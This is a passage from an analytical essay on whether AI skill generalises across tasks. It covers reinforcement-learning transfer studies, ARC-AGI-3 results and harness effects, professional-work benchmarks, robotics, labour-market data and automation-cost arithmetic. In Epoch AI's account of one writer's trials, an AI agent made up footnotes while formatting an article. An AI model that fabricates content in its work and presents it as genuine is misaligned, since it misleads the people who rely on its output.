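| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

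Reinforcement learning improved the model on all twelve tests, eight of which were unrelated to maths. Training by imitation improved its competition maths almost as much but made it much worse at following instructions. The training method can therefore matter as much as the training material.

The average gain outside maths is misleadingly large because most of it comes from the planning test. Scores on the four tests of science, programming, planning and medicine rose by about 21 points on average, but by only 9.5 if planning is excluded. Planning scores started very low and rose by nearly the same huge amount under both training methods. The untrained model may have been better at planning than its score suggested, and may simply have failed to give its answers in the required form.

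Huan and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning changed the model's internal states and choice of words less than imitation did. On maths problems it mostly affected connecting words such as "But" and "So", whereas imitation also affected many words irrelevant to the task. Part of what carried over may be a habit of stopping to reconsider a step, which would help in many subjects.

### The same training on other models

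In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B-Base and a Google model of similar size, Gemma-3-12B-IT, on the same maths data. Both models improved at maths, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming without improving everything else. So Huan and colleagues' result doesn't hold for every model, and what a model gains from maths training depends partly on what it learned before.

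How much skill carries over also depends on the subject. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a smaller Qwen model practised maths, science, logic or puzzles. Practice in any of the four improved its maths, but its logic and puzzle-solving improved mainly with practice in those subjects. Maths practice raised its score on GPQA, the science test, from 10.7% to 19.6%. Both scores are below the 25% or so expected from guessing, as GPQA questions normally offer four options, so some of the gain probably came from learning how to present an answer.

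*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on ordinary chat requests, with a second model rating the answers, improved a model's maths and programming nearly as much as training on maths did. The training therefore probably teaches the model little new maths, and more likely makes it better at using what it already learned from text. The survey *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, and attributes the strong transfer between maths, code and science to the large amount of all three in the text that models first learn from. If that is right, we should expect less transfer to work that people seldom write about.

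### New abilities or better use of old ones?

Cheng and colleagues tested this by giving trained and untrained models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. Most often, and especially in maths, the trained model solved more problems than the untrained one on a single attempt but fewer when both had 1,024 attempts. Training had made the model more reliable but unable to find some solutions. On BoxNet, a puzzle that the untrained Qwen model almost always failed on a single attempt, maths training improved both results. The share of puzzles solved rose from 3.8% to 9.9% on one attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts.

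They also sorted the Qwen model's answers to 240 questions by strategy. In 16 attempts at each question, the model used an average of 3.24 different strategies before training and 2.66 afterwards. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that the untrained model hadn't tried on that question, although it might have done so with more attempts.

To explain these results, Cheng and colleagues propose a mathematical model in which a system first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. In the simplest case, training eliminates the strategies that the training problems don't favour and leaves the relative odds of the rest unchanged. Suppose that before training, a system would try strategy A on a new problem 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. If the training problems favour only A and B, their shares rise to 62.5% and 37.5%, and C's falls to zero.

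Training makes a problem that only strategy B can solve easier, but it makes one that needs strategy C impossible, even though ten attempts before training would have included C at least once 89% of the time. Training can therefore help with one task and harm another without adding any new strategy. This resembles Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of identical elements, with strategies as the elements. But the model assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it can't rule out that reinforcement learning sometimes creates new ones.

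### Longer programming tasks

Most of these experiments use short questions, which are a poor guide to work that takes hours. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained a much larger open model, Kimi K2.7 Code, on 1,700 expert-written programming tasks. The reward was the share of hidden checks the model's work passed, but it dropped to zero if the model broke something that had worked before. Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, which sells training tasks, so they have an interest in the result.

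The model improved on all six outside benchmarks, by between 4.7 and 20 percentage points. The smallest gain, from 60.1% to 64.8%, was on a benchmark with the same format as part of the training. The largest was on SWE-Marathon, where the task is to build complete software systems that might take experts up to 400 hours. The model's successes there rose from one in 20 to five in 20. These numbers are too small to measure the gain precisely.

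On one benchmark, the untrained model's typical failed attempt still passed 86% of the required tests. The model lost points by overlooking a requirement, testing too little, breaking existing features or relying on something it hadn't checked. The trained model avoided these mistakes on the tasks that only it solved. Mehta and colleagues conclude that it had learned "a way of finishing work" and little new knowledge. This would be a much broader skill than knowing a programming language, and accountants and builders need it too.

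However, all six benchmarks involve computer work, mostly programming. Mehta and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment from their group that tested transfer between less similar kinds of work. Training a model on office work, with no software engineering, raised its score on a programming benchmark from 20.5% to 26.3%. The gain is modest, but this kind of transfer would make each new job cheaper to automate.

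### Puzzles built to be unfamiliar

François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI benchmarks to test models on problems they hadn't practised. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills across a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks differ from that experience. If two players reach the same standard at a new game from the same starting point, the one who needed less practice is more intelligent by this definition, so a score alone can't measure intelligence.

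Chollet's first benchmark, released in 2019, consists of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) says that scores stayed below 20% until 2024. Models now solve nearly all of the puzzles, but the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, suspects that these models were trained on puzzles of this kind. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's number code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. A developer can also have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, so that a new puzzle closely resembles ones the model has trained on.

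ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games on a grid. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. The foundation keeps most of the games private and deliberately made these different from the public ones. The benchmark compares the number of actions a model takes with the number a typical successful human player takes. The score for each level is (h/a)², where h is the human's number of actions and a is the model's, so a model that takes twice as many actions scores 25%. Later levels count for more, and a cap limits the reward for using fewer actions than the human.

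The foundation stops a model once it has taken five times as many actions as a human, so any completed level earns at least 4%. The best model at release, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.50%. It therefore completed at most an eighth of the levels, counted by weight.

| Model | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | ARC Prize's own | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | ARC Prize's own | 7.8% |
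| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | ARC Prize's own | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | ARC Prize's own | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's memory features | 99.9% |

The foundation says that people can solve all of the games, meaning that at least two out of ten testers finished each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the easier public games.

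### How much of the rise came from memory?

The two Astra scores differ because of the *harness*, the program that connects a model to the games and determines what information it retains. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model writes. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game again after every move because the official harness discarded its private reasoning and eventually its oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old material raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

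Astra gained even more from similar features, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 96.7% with them even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports wrongly compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that same harness, which is still a very large rise in a few months. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that another harness lifted Claude Opus 5 from 30.16% to 99.95%, but it was promoting its makers' own product.

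A harness can also contain specialised help. Before the release, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried those harnesses on the rest. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. This objection applies less to general memory features, since any long task requires a worker to remember what has already happened.

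### What if developers trained on similar games?

With OpenAI's memory features, Astra took fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. It recorded the rules and its plans in a compact notation of its own. But ARC Prize counts only the actions taken in the game, so its measure leaves out any practice during training. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI trained Astra on thousands of similar games, but if it did, the model would be less intelligent by Chollet's definition than its score suggests.

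Even so, the private games contain rules that Astra had to discover through play. It can evidently learn new games of this kind, which the models of March 2026 could hardly do. This takes more than memorising solutions, though it may not mean that Astra can learn any kind of task. ARC Prize considers the result progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is much more open-ended.

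An employer would care less than Chollet about how much practice a model has had. If a developer can cheaply generate unlimited practice for a job, a model that learns inefficiently can still do the job well. A program can create and score computer games, but realistic nursing practice is harder to generate. Inefficient learning is therefore a bigger obstacle in some occupations than in others.

### Uneven ability

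The foundation's paper argues that current reasoning models can automate any area in which they have enough knowledge and a program can check their answers exactly. It says that people's reasoning, by contrast, is not limited by their knowledge of a subject. This contrast is overstated, since chess masters lose much of their advantage on random positions and physics students need a lot of practice to see which law applies. But the claim about checkable answers helps explain why models are so much better at some tasks than others.

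*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, written in early 2026 by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates the difference using a model's *time horizon*. This is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half of the time. The researcher estimated that the horizon was about 20 times longer for programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas than for a standard set of tasks. He had expected it to be four times longer. Easy checking helps because developers can train the model on such tasks and because the model can test its own work and fix mistakes as it goes.

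In his own trials, models did the equivalent of three to twelve months of useful work on large software projects, but on an AI research problem that required good ideas, they did the equivalent of a few days to a little over a week. He thinks judgement in unclear cases carries over poorly from one area to another, and comes mainly from the original training on text or from practice in the area itself. These are one person's impressions, and newer models have appeared since, but they suggest that careful working habits carry over more easily than good judgement.

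### The market for training tasks

AI developers pay firms to build copies of Slack, Salesforce, Gmail and other software for their models to practise in, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*. The firms can combine these copies into longer exercises, such as a programming job in which a colleague changes the request halfway through. Patel takes this spending as a sign that models still generalise poorly, since people don't need to rehearse every piece of software they might use at work.

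Those who expect more from this training can point to language models, which replaced many separate systems after training on a huge variety of text. Practice on enough different jobs might likewise produce a general ability to do office work. Surge AI's results give this some support, since training on 1,700 tasks improved performance on longer and quite different ones. But variety is much more expensive to get in tasks than in text, because somebody has to build each exercise and a way to score it, whereas people had already written the text for other reasons.

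AI companies' purchases of training exercises are weak evidence for either side. A company might buy Excel exercises because its models can't learn Excel otherwise, or because its customers want fewer mistakes in their spreadsheets. Even very capable employees get training in the work their firm most depends on. Measuring whether a model needs less practice for each additional job would be more informative.

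### Learning on the job

Patel's challenge to the AI companies depends on whether models will soon learn from their daily work, as employees do. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that he was less sceptical about many of Patel's points, but he agreed that a key question is how far progress depends on such learning.

In ARC-AGI-3, a model has to learn each game while playing it. The results show that a model can learn the rules of a small world within one session if it has access to its earlier reasoning. But people can finish each game in about twenty minutes, whereas a new employee may need months to learn which customers pay late and which colleague to ask about a contract. The model also learns a game without changing its parameters, so it retains only what it records in notes or summaries.

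A company could instead keep training the model on its own work. That would store the lessons more permanently, but it might damage other skills, as maths training did in some of Cheng and colleagues' experiments. For example, a model trained mostly on routine invoices might become less likely to try the strategy that an unusual invoice requires.

### Is human intelligence itself general?

All of these comparisons treat people as the example of general intelligence. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argue that this is a mistake. They say evolution made people good at the tasks that mattered for survival, and that we feel general only because we can't see what we are unable to do. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player in history. It isn't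 hard to write a program that plays far better than he does, so they conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, objected to this view in December 2025, saying that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He called brains "extremely general" and argued that they can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

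The Carlsen example is weak because it shows a limit on how well people play chess, not on the range of things they can learn. Evolution didn't prepare anyone for chess, yet most people can learn it. Hassabis's argument is also of limited use, since an employer can't use a skill that people would need unlimited time to learn. The share of all possible problems that people can handle hardly matters for the automation of work. People can learn all the jobs that people now do, so a machine with the same range would be general enough.

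Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every problem. But the theorem covers all possible problems, including ones without any pattern, whereas real jobs have much in common, such as language, arithmetic and physical objects. Their argument about limited resources is better. A system that must both predict protein structures and fold laundry has to divide its capacity between the two tasks, and AlphaFold, which greatly improved protein structure prediction, is a specialised program.

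They accept, however, that a broad system might match a specialised one by developing specialised parts of its own. Some large models already use different subsets of their parameters for different inputs. Customers could then buy one general product that contains many specialised parts.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose judging AI by how quickly it acquires new skills. This measure is close to Chollet's definition of intelligence, and also to what determines the cost of adapting AI to a new job. A system that learned each occupation within days would do well on it, even if it had to specialise anew for each one. Such a system could also automate work about as fast as one that was general in Hassabis's sense.

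## How well do AI systems do the work of actual occupations?

Polanyi remarked that we know more than we can tell, and in 2014 the labour economist David Autor used this idea to explain which work computers had taken over. Programmers had to write down every step, so computers replaced people at bookkeeping, filing and repetitive factory work, where the rules were easy to state. Computers did much less of the work of managers, who rely on judgement, or of cleaners and waiters, who rely on common sense and a feel for their surroundings. Autor called the difficulty of programming such tacit skills *Polanyi's paradox*. On his account, tasks people can't spell out will be hard to automate, whether they are well or badly paid.

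*Moravec's paradox* is a related prediction about perception and movement. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make a computer play draughts as well as an adult, but very hard to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. He argued that evolution had refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is so recent that people aren't very good at it and therefore find it hard.

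The broad version of Polanyi's paradox, that know-how resists automation when people cannot state it, has already failed. Nobody can fully explain how they recognise a face or write a clear letter, yet programs now do both. Autor described how engineers can get around the problem by simplifying a machine's surroundings so that it needs less judgement, or by having it infer the unspoken rules from examples. This leaves the narrower prediction that know-how resists automation when people can neither state it nor supply enough examples of it.

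### The same model on two tests of paid work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's test of office work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its tasks, which come from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote from a price list. Experts compare the model's work with a professional's and say which they prefer, or call it a tie.

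*Remote Labor Index* (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on whole projects that freelancers had already completed, mostly for clients on the website Upwork. The researchers paid the freelancers for the client's instructions, the input files and the finished work. One project was to design an advertisement for a tree-care company, and another was to redraw an engagement ring with a different stone. Human evaluators decide whether the AI's version is at least as good as the freelancer's and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The share of projects that pass is the *automation rate*.

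Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compare the two tests with a third, APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law:

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, devised by experts | 480, devised by experts | 240 real projects |
| Usual output | Documents and spreadsheets | Short written answers | Designs, video, audio, 3D models |
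| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Information supplied | Only what is needed | Many irrelevant files as well | Only what is needed |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

If two equally good professionals were compared on GDPval and 14% of comparisons were ties, as they were for the leading model in February, each would win or tie 57% of the time, not 100%. The leading model's 74% was therefore already better than parity in the graders' opinion.

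Scores have risen since then. GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of its GDPval comparisons, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. The same model completed only 6.3% of the RLI projects. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved the best RLI result in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, 15.8%, or about 38 of the 240 projects.

### Why the results differ so much

Missing background information can't explain the gap, because both tests give the model everything it needs. Length doesn't seem to explain it either. An RLI project takes a person about four times as long as a task in the other test, but the Center for AI Safety found that within the RLI, models do no worse on projects that took people longer. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe music or playtest a live game, which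 a skilled person can do quickly.

The type of work seems to matter more. Many RLI projects require the worker to operate specialised software and judge the result by eye or ear. Brand and Burnham point out that the index leans towards multimedia because its designers chose projects that evaluators could inspect in a web browser. They also think early tests understated what models could do, because models had only an hour per project and little relevant software. Later tests allowed up to 24 hours, supplied more than 30 professional programs and added a second AI agent to criticise the work. Some of the rise from 2.5% at the index's release to 15.8% therefore comes from these changes.

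Professional standards are another obstacle. Mazeika and colleagues first tried scoring projects against detailed checklists, but found that work could meet every item and still look unprofessional, particularly in design. Fable 5's engagement ring, for instance, looked much better than earlier attempts, but the evaluators objected to its crudely rounded prongs. The client's instructions didn't mention the prongs, but a jeweller would probably notice them at once. An analysis of early failures in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* found poor quality in 45.6% of them and incomplete work in 35.7%.

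Unstated standards also make this work hard to grade automatically. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its ratings of older models' overall success agreed with people's. The AI judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as human judges did. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this. Without reliable automatic grading, it is also harder to train AI systems on such work than on mathematics.

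AI systems also struggle with work that isn't visual. In Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, the highest score is 27.4% on 1,749 legal tasks that lawyers wrote, which call for text such as memos and marked-up contracts. In Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which covers 55 sub-industries, the leading model passes 45.9% of the tasks but scores 77.4%, presumably because the score gives credit for unfinished work. A model can therefore do most of a professional task and still leave a client with something unusable. GDPval's standard is easier to meet, since a flawed document wins if the grader prefers it to the expert's version.

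These results partly fit the specialised view. If models had the same few general abilities as people, a model that could write an expert's report should learn the conventions of ring design easily. But the improvement counts against the idea that each area needs its own advance. The same general models got better at jewellery, animation and floor plans within eight months, and nobody had to invent a separate method for each.

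### What the tests leave out

A model that did well on all these tests might still be a poor employee. Brand and Burnham note that each task has one set of instructions and one set of results, whereas real clients change their minds and answer questions. The tasks also omit a company's policies, strategy and habits, and their designers removed private information, which may have made the files simpler. OpenAI accepts that GDPval doesn't test whether a model can build context or improve its work over several drafts.

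The tests also miss many kinds of work. *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work* reports that a group of existing benchmarks together covered 56.5% of work activities but 85.4% of 41 broad skills. A model that has mastered those skills should do well at most of the untested activities if competence is mostly general, but if it is mostly specialised, high scores provide little information about those activities.

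In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), one of its writers describes asking AI models to do three tasks from his own work, which were to rebuild an interactive economic model, write a newsletter article and publish a finished one. The rebuilt economic model worked but made wrong predictions. After about forty comments, the article still had so many small faults that he would rather have started again. Publishing was the most tedious task for him, two hours of mostly copying and formatting, but one agent couldn't reliably copy the text and another made up the footnotes.

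He sees this as an office example of Moravec's paradox, because the models struggled most with the routine steps. But he spent only 30 to 60 minutes on each task, and newer models have replaced the ones he used. GPT-5.5 scores 78.7% on OSWorld-Verified, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, so that weakness is probably much smaller now.

A lack of local knowledge may last longer. Claude, for example, knew too little about the writer's preferences, which a new colleague would normally learn over several articles. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported that models also struggled to learn from repeated attempts at a complex board game. This supports the narrower version of Polanyi's paradox, since a firm's unwritten habits are in neither its instructions nor the models' training text. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* adds that people who use AI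 at work still mostly use it for only part of a task.

### Robots at work

The most successful robots work where mistakes matter little or where engineers control the surroundings. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reports that robots already deliver food, inspect underwater cables and carry goods around warehouses. Amazon's Vulcan picks up items as different as books and bags of sweets at close to human speed, but it works in an area without people and signals for help when it can't handle something. Controlling the surroundings in this way is Autor's first way around Polanyi's paradox. Robots still struggle outside controlled settings, though the *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026) describes self-driving vehicles as a notable exception.

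Handling objects is much harder than moving around. A robot can cross a room safely even if it is ten centimetres off course, but it will miss a glass by that distance. Rivière and Denain's examples show how much depends on the object:

- One company's robots folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial customers in three months, and 99% were acceptable.
- Physical Intelligence, another robotics company, reports 95% success at folding T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans.
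- The best attempt at assembling IKEA furniture only positions one type of plank, while a person does all the screwing.
- No robot has shown that it can learn new recipes from a few demonstrations.

Ticong (2026) reports in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* that, by another measure in the AI Index, robots fail at about 88% of household tasks. Developers chose the towel and T-shirt tasks and trained robots for them, so the high success rates on those tasks are a poor guide to housework in general.

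Moravec's prediction therefore still holds well for manual skills, but much less well for vision and navigation. His evolutionary explanation is less certain than the prediction itself, because robots' lack of training data on touch and force could also explain why they struggle with manual skills.

Rivière and Denain consider transfer to new objects, places and tasks the main bottleneck. For most of the tasks in one set of difficult challenges, Physical Intelligence used only a little extra data (less than nine hours), but its robots succeeded only about 52% of the time. Its robots have also folded unfamiliar clothes in unfamiliar homes, but they haven't shown the same range with keys and locks.

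General training is nevertheless overtaking separate training for each task. The Toyota Research Institute compared a broadly trained model, adapted to each task, with models trained on a single task, in 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. The broadly trained model did at least as well on nearly all tasks. Like the results for language, this counts against Hanson's claim that learning is specialised.

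But a general model for text can't necessarily control a robot arm. Anthropic found that its models handled objects far better when they could use a separate program already trained to turn camera images and instructions into movements. Adding a language model as supervisor made results slightly worse on tasks the program could do alone, even with the best supervisors, but the strongest language models helped on tasks it couldn't. Hanson would recognise this as a system of modules, although each acquired its skills through broad training.

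### How a support tool passed on experts' habits

Polanyi's paradox suggests that experienced workers should be the hardest to imitate, because much of what they know is unspoken. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond tested something close to this in *Generative AI at Work*, first released in 2023. They studied 5,179 customer-support agents at a software company that introduced an AI tool in stages. The tool read each typed conversation and suggested replies, which the agent could use or ignore. It had learned from past conversations, especially those of the most successful agents.

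Agents with the tool resolved 14% more problems per hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents improved by 34%, while the most experienced and skilled hardly improved. Agents with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The less skilled agents' messages also became more like those of the best agents. When the tool temporarily stopped working, agents who had been using it still did better than before they had it, so they had apparently learned from it.

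The tool could learn the best agents' habits from the conversations, without the agents having to explain what they did. This is strong evidence against the broad version of Polanyi's paradox. The result also fits the claim that competent adults rely on specific know-how, since a few months' worth of habits made such a difference. A general method learned that know-how easily because almost everything that happens in a support conversation appears in the text, whereas a plumber's work leaves no comparable record.

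The experiment doesn't show that the tool could replace the best agents. They gained little from it, perhaps because it mostly suggested what they already did. Agents also decided which suggestions to use, and Brynjolfsson and his colleagues didn't test the tool without them.

### Why have young workers lost ground?

Employment records for young workers seem to support Polanyi's paradox. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen track employment by age and occupation using data from a large American payroll company. In an August 2026 update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", they reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They found nothing similar among older workers. An earlier version of the study had put the decline at 13%, according to Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*.

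They suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and manuals, before it replaces the tacit knowledge people gain from experience. A new graduate has mostly codified knowledge, while a 45-year-old colleague also knows which shortcuts fail and which customers complain. If this is right, tacit knowledge still protects workers, though perhaps only until AI systems can learn on the job. The customer-support study suggests that this protection is weak wherever a firm keeps detailed records of its best people at work.

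The decline has other possible explanations. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology firms had hired too many people during the pandemic, so they might have cut back on junior programmers even without AI. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues addressed this by comparing workers within the same firm, which removes the effect of anything that changed equally for all of a firm's staff. They also found the decline outside technology firms. These checks make interest rates unlikely to explain the whole decline, but they can't rule out every other change that affected junior staff in particular occupations.

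Firms may also find it easier to stop hiring than to dismiss people. According to Transformer, businesses told the Federal Reserve that even modest use of AI let them leave some jobs unfilled or skip a year's intake. Young people would then suffer most because more of them are looking for work, even if AI could do older workers' jobs equally well. Researchers could distinguish this from the codified-knowledge explanation by checking whether experienced applicants from outside the firm also find it harder to get hired.

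Freelance work gives a rough version of that test, because clients hire for each contract and have nobody to dismiss. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. We should expect this gap if experience protects people. However, clients may label a project "entry-level" because it is small and simple, rather than because it needs no experience.

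A study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang found evidence to the contrary. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), they followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through more than two million contracts between 2021 and early 2026. In the work most exposed to language models, freelancers' profiles, education, job history and ratings became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who would be hired, while their hourly rates became more useful. Clients in these categories apparently came to care less about experience and more about price.

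AI may remove many simple projects and also narrow the differences between freelancers who compete for the rest, which would reconcile the findings. The customer-support tool narrowed differences similarly. But clients may also trust profiles less because AI can write an impressive one for anybody. If so, a fall in profiles' predictive power doesn't show that experience has become less valuable.

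The market has changed more than the RLI alone would suggest. AI fails most RLI projects, whose median cost was $200, yet Upwork says that AI has particularly affected contracts worth $500 or less. This is partly because much of the lost work was writing and translation, where models are stronger. Clients may also accept work that a professional would reject. The Transformer article mentions a relative of its writer who lost her job because "AI could do it worse for free." A test that requires work as good as a professional's therefore underestimates how much work AI can displace.

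OpenAI and Upwork emphasise the work that AI creates. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* reports larger budgets, more hours and new combinations of skills in AI-related projects. Both companies have an interest in this conclusion. Huxiu reports that the number of contracts in one generative-AI category rose by 90% in a year, while the average income from them fell by 13%. New kinds of freelance work are compatible with either view of competence, because people may be good at them through general ability or through skills they already had.

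### More code but few extra releases

Programming has had more help from AI than almost any other occupation, so it should show early what happens when part of a job takes much less work. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found in 2026 that AI tools raised coding activity by as much as 180%. Releases of finished software rose by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise correspondingly.

On the specialised view, this is because writing code is only one of the skills that software development requires. Somebody also has to find out what users want, check that the program is safe and fit it into a larger system, and a tool that writes code quickly may be poor at all of these. Brand and Burnham similarly expected people in other office jobs to spend less time producing work and more time planning and checking it.

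The figures fit the general view just as well. Suppose a company hired a programmer who could do every part of the job but only let her write code. Her colleagues would still have to approve each change, so releases would rise much less than the amount of code. This limit would come from how the company divided up the work, and it would disappear if the company trusted her with the rest. The extra code may also be less valuable than the old code, because people try more ideas when trying them takes less work, and users have limited time for new software. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to measure how well AI plans and checks the work when companies allow it to.

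## How fast, and in what order, would each view have work automated?

The researcher Matthew Barnett uses two sets of invented prices to show how much adaptation cost matters. In the first case, companies have to spend $1 trillion to automate each task in the economy, such as translating, stacking boxes or driving. They would start with the most profitable task and automate the others as economic growth made them affordable. In the second case, a general system costs $999 billion to build, and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion. The first task still costs $1 trillion, but if the economy contains 1,000 tasks, automating them all costs $1,000 trillion in the first case and about $2 trillion in the second. Barnett concluded that in the second case companies would go very quickly from automating almost nothing to automating almost anything, which is the opposite of what Hanson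 predicted.

Real costs could also lie in between. If the general system costs F and each adaptation costs c, automating n tasks costs F + nc. In the table, the first task always costs $1 trillion, while c varies. The table assumes that companies spend $1 trillion in the first year and 10% more in each later year.

| General system | Adapting it to each task | Total for 1,000 tasks | Tasks automated after ten years | Years to automate all 1,000 |
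|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 trillion | $1,000 trillion | 15 | 48 |
| $900 billion | $100 billion | $101 trillion | 150 | 25 |
| $990 billion | $10 billion | $11 trillion | all | 8 |
| $999 billion | $1 billion | $2 trillion | all | 2 |

Adaptation cost also affects the order in which companies automate tasks. Suppose that automating the most valuable task is worth $20 trillion, the second half as much, the third a third as much, and so on. If adapting a system to each task costs $1 trillion, only the first 20 are worth automating. At $100 billion, 200 are, and at $10 billion, all of them are. If the specialised view is right, companies should automate large occupations first and small trades such as piano tuning much later, even if those trades are no harder to automate. If adaptation is cheap, the size of an occupation hardly matters, and the order depends more on what the general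 system can do. Office work of every kind might then come before any work that requires skilled hands.

Adaptation costs may also fall as developers automate more tasks, because some of what a system learns on one task transfers to others. Suppose the first task costs $1 trillion and each doubling in the number of automated tasks cuts the cost of the next one by 20%. The thousandth task then costs $108 billion, and all thousand together cost about $159 trillion. If each doubling halves the cost instead, the thousandth task costs $1 billion and the total is $7.5 trillion. In both cases the first few tasks are very expensive, so early spending is a poor guide to later costs.

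### What would reveal the adaptation cost?

The best evidence would be developers' own records of how much expert help and practice each additional occupation took. Outsiders seldom see these records, so they have to rely on indirect signs.

One sign of which view is right is whether AI improves at many tasks together or at a few at a time. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) compared these patterns using more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. Experienced workers evaluated AI models' work on these tasks more than 60,000 times. If developers had to automate one kind of work after another, we would expect abrupt jumps in narrow groups of tasks, which the paper calls "crashing waves". Mertens and colleagues found little evidence of these. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success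 rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, they expect models to complete most text-based tasks to a minimally sufficient standard 88% to 97% of the time by 2030.

A low adaptation cost should produce broad, steady improvement, but developers may instead be producing it by paying to train every skill at once, which could also explain the general factor in benchmark scores. The study also covers only tasks that a language model can attempt, so it leaves out the work where adaptation is likely to cost the most.

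### Tasks that still need a person

A *bottleneck task* is one that still needs a person and so limits how much a firm gains by automating the tasks around it. Suppose free, instant AI takes over 90% of the hours in a job, and a person must still do the other 10%. A worker can now spend all her time on the part that used to take a tenth of it, so her output can rise at most tenfold. If AI takes over half the hours, her output can at most double. The limit is lower if she has to wait for the AI. If the AI does its 90% in a tenth of the time she used to take, her output rises by a factor of 1 / (0.1 + 0.09), or about 5.3.

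Going from 90% to 99% raises the limit from tenfold to a hundredfold, and automating the last 1% removes it. The two views therefore differ most over the last few tasks in each job. If competence consists of many separate skills, each of those tasks may need separate work, which could delay full automation for decades. If it rests on a few general abilities, a system that can do 90% of a job may soon be able to do the rest.

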